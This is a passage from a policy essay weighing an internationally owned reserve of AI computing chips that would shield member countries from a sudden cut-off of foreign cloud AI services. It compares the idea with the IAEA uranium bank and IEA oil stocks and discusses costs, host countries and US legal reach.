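Insurance also works best when members make claims at different times. The June order applied to every foreign user at once. If all 20 members drew on the reserve together, each would get 500 chips, which is enough for essential services by the estimate above but too few to train a large model. The uranium bank could also run short if many countries drew on it at the same time.

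### Preparing before the cut-off

Chips alone don't provide a working service, just as the IAEA's uranium still has to be made into fuel. The customer also needs its data, its software and a model on the reserve's machines, and it may not be able to retrieve any of them after the old provider closes its account.

Copying everything during the emergency would be too slow. For one petabyte of government records (10¹⁵ bytes) over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes:

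8 × 10¹⁵ bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

Members would therefore have to store encrypted copies with the reserve from the start, update them every night and keep the keys themselves. They should also practise starting up from those copies, because software tends to fail the first time it runs somewhere new.

How hard it would be to move a customer to the reserve depends on what the customer was renting. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish infrastructure services, which give users direct access to the hardware, from platform services, which add ready-made tools. Platform services are easier to use, and Dennis and colleagues think they would bring computing to more people. But an application built on one company's tools may need rewriting before it can run elsewhere, so countries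 with the fewest engineers could be the hardest to move.

The reserve's largest gap may be the model. A ministry that used Claude or ChatGPT through an interface never had the weights, so chips alone will not restore the service. Anthropic or OpenAI could deposit a sealed copy with the reserve, but neither is likely to want its most valuable file in a building that many governments have a claim on, and a government order that cut off the service could also cover the copy. The practical substitute is an open-weight model that the ministry has tested beforehand.

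### Aid, membership benefits and insurance

Most existing proposals for shared computing have purposes other than protecting countries against a cut-off. Dennis and colleagues group many of them under "benefit sharing" and name three motives: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the foreign-policy interests of the leading AI states. Countries could pool computing as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN, with access depending on where users are and whether their work would help poorer countries. Other ideas include regional compute "banks" and subsidies for cloud services. All of these would be in use every day, and a pool already full of researchers could not help a country that had been cut off unless those researchers had agreed to make room.

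Dennis and colleagues say one advantage of cloud computing is that a donor can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needs change. But a customer may worry that the donor will withdraw access for political reasons. Dennis and colleagues recognise this problem, warning that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones.

A "Gavi for AI" would be another form of aid, modelled on the alliance of governments and foundations that has bought vaccines in bulk since 2000. Fabro Steibel, of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, proposed it on a panel in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). One group would manage the money, another would decide what to buy and a third would share out the computing. Steibel said Brazil had 0.2% of the world's computing power. Buying together should get poorer countries a better price,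 but it would not increase the supply of chips, and Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI pointed out that everyone was short of computing.

At the same panel, a Canadian official announced $10 million from Canadian and British development bodies for an "equal compute network". That sum would rent about 400 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour each.

The American and British national research programmes serve domestic users, as would CalCompute, a "public AI compute reserve" proposed in California and described in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025). These programmes could still become useful to a reserve. Universities already share such machines and wait their turn, so universities are natural candidates for the lower-priority users who give way in an emergency.

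Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using access to computing to reward states that follow the rules. He describes four institutions: national regulation of the largest training runs, an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor that regulation, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models. Under his proposal, only states with a certified system of regulation could import advanced chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly includes losing access to "governed compute pools" among the penalties for serious or repeated violations.

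These schemes would give governments another reason to cut off a country's computing. That may be reasonable, since the uranium bank also turns away countries with a poor safeguards record. The agency Belfield proposes could supply the yearly certificate that a reserve needs, but he expects such institutions to take years or decades to set up. Neither work includes a guarantee that a compliant state would keep its computing if it had a dispute with the US government over something else.

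The proposal closest to insurance appeared in Just Security, an American law and policy journal. Like-minded states would sign formal agreements to guarantee access to AI and reduce the risk of a cut-off. The model is the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries founded after the 1973 oil crisis. Its members must hold emergency oil reserves and act together when supplies fail.

Under a computing reserve modelled on shared oil stocks, ten countries could each promise to free 1,000 chips in their public clusters whenever a member lost its supply. No single host would control the reserve, and nobody would have to pay for a new data centre. Computing would be harder to share than oil, because a refinery can use oil from many sources with modest adjustments, while the customer would have to prepare its software for several different clusters. The reserve would also depend on governments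 keeping their promise when their own researchers wanted the chips.

### Could Washington stop the reserve too?

The most serious objection is that a government able to stop commercial access could stop the reserve by the same means. American law can reach the company that runs the data centre, the chips inside it and the developer of the model. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) describes the United States as assembling the legal tools to switch off frontier AI infrastructure. One of them, the Remote Access Security Act, would cover foreigners' remote use of an Nvidia chip in Geneva if the Senate passed it.

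A neutral host and an international owner would solve part of this problem. If an international body owned chips in Switzerland, as the IAEA owns its uranium in Kazakhstan, the United States could not order their electricity shut off. The operator could keep serving a member that the United States wanted to isolate, but it would later lose access to repairs, software updates and replacement chips. Its staff and bankers might also face sanctions, as officials of the International Criminal Court did. The reserve would then decline over a few years, which is far better for the customer than losing everything at once.

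The country hosting the reserve could cut the electricity, seize the machines or try to read other governments' data. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) calls trust a central challenge of shared infrastructure. It also discusses digital embassies, which are data centres abroad that remain under the customer state's legal authority. A treaty could give the reserve similar protection, and trusted execution environments could keep members' data unreadable to the host.

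Choosing a host country is also difficult. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, an otherwise obvious candidate, and the United Arab Emirates has come under Iranian attack. Wherever the reserve was located, the US government could refuse to allow chip exports to a facility whose purpose was to withstand American orders.

Having several owners does not remove this dependence if they all buy from Nvidia. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that only the United States and China can build the whole range of AI technology themselves, and that either could cut off other states with little or no warning. Independence from both would take two separate sets of machines, one American and one Chinese, running open-weight models that work on either. China has few chips to spare, and the United States would probably object. Spreading the reserve among smaller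 cloud companies could expose the copies of many governments' records that it would hold. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in September 2026 that these companies had limited cybersecurity.

Owners can still make a cut-off more damaging to the government that orders it. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea were members, a US order to cut off the reserve would hurt countries whose machines and components American chip companies need. Washington could still give that order, but it would be unlikely to do so by accident.

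The objection understates the risk of an accidental cutoff. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that American officials had not seriously considered the June order's effect on allies. The United States could license the reserve in advance and agree that a general order would apply to it only if the order named it. Officials in a hurry would then have to decide separately whether to cut off allied hospitals. Russia made a comparable concession when it promised export licences for the Angarsk reserve. A later president or Congress could revoke the American promise, but the reserve would have protected its members until then. The promise may be hard to get, since the European Union has not obtained even a simpler one.

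A country that expects deliberate American sanctions should not rely on any of these arrangements. At the price of Cassava's African data centres, 500 chips of its own would cost about $30 million, or $6 million a year over five years, before electricity and staff. That is half the cost of its share of an idle reserve with 20 members, and the country could use the chips in the meantime. The interruptible reserve, at $3.6 million, is the only version that clearly costs less than a small national stock, and it depends on other countries' researchers giving up their machines when asked.
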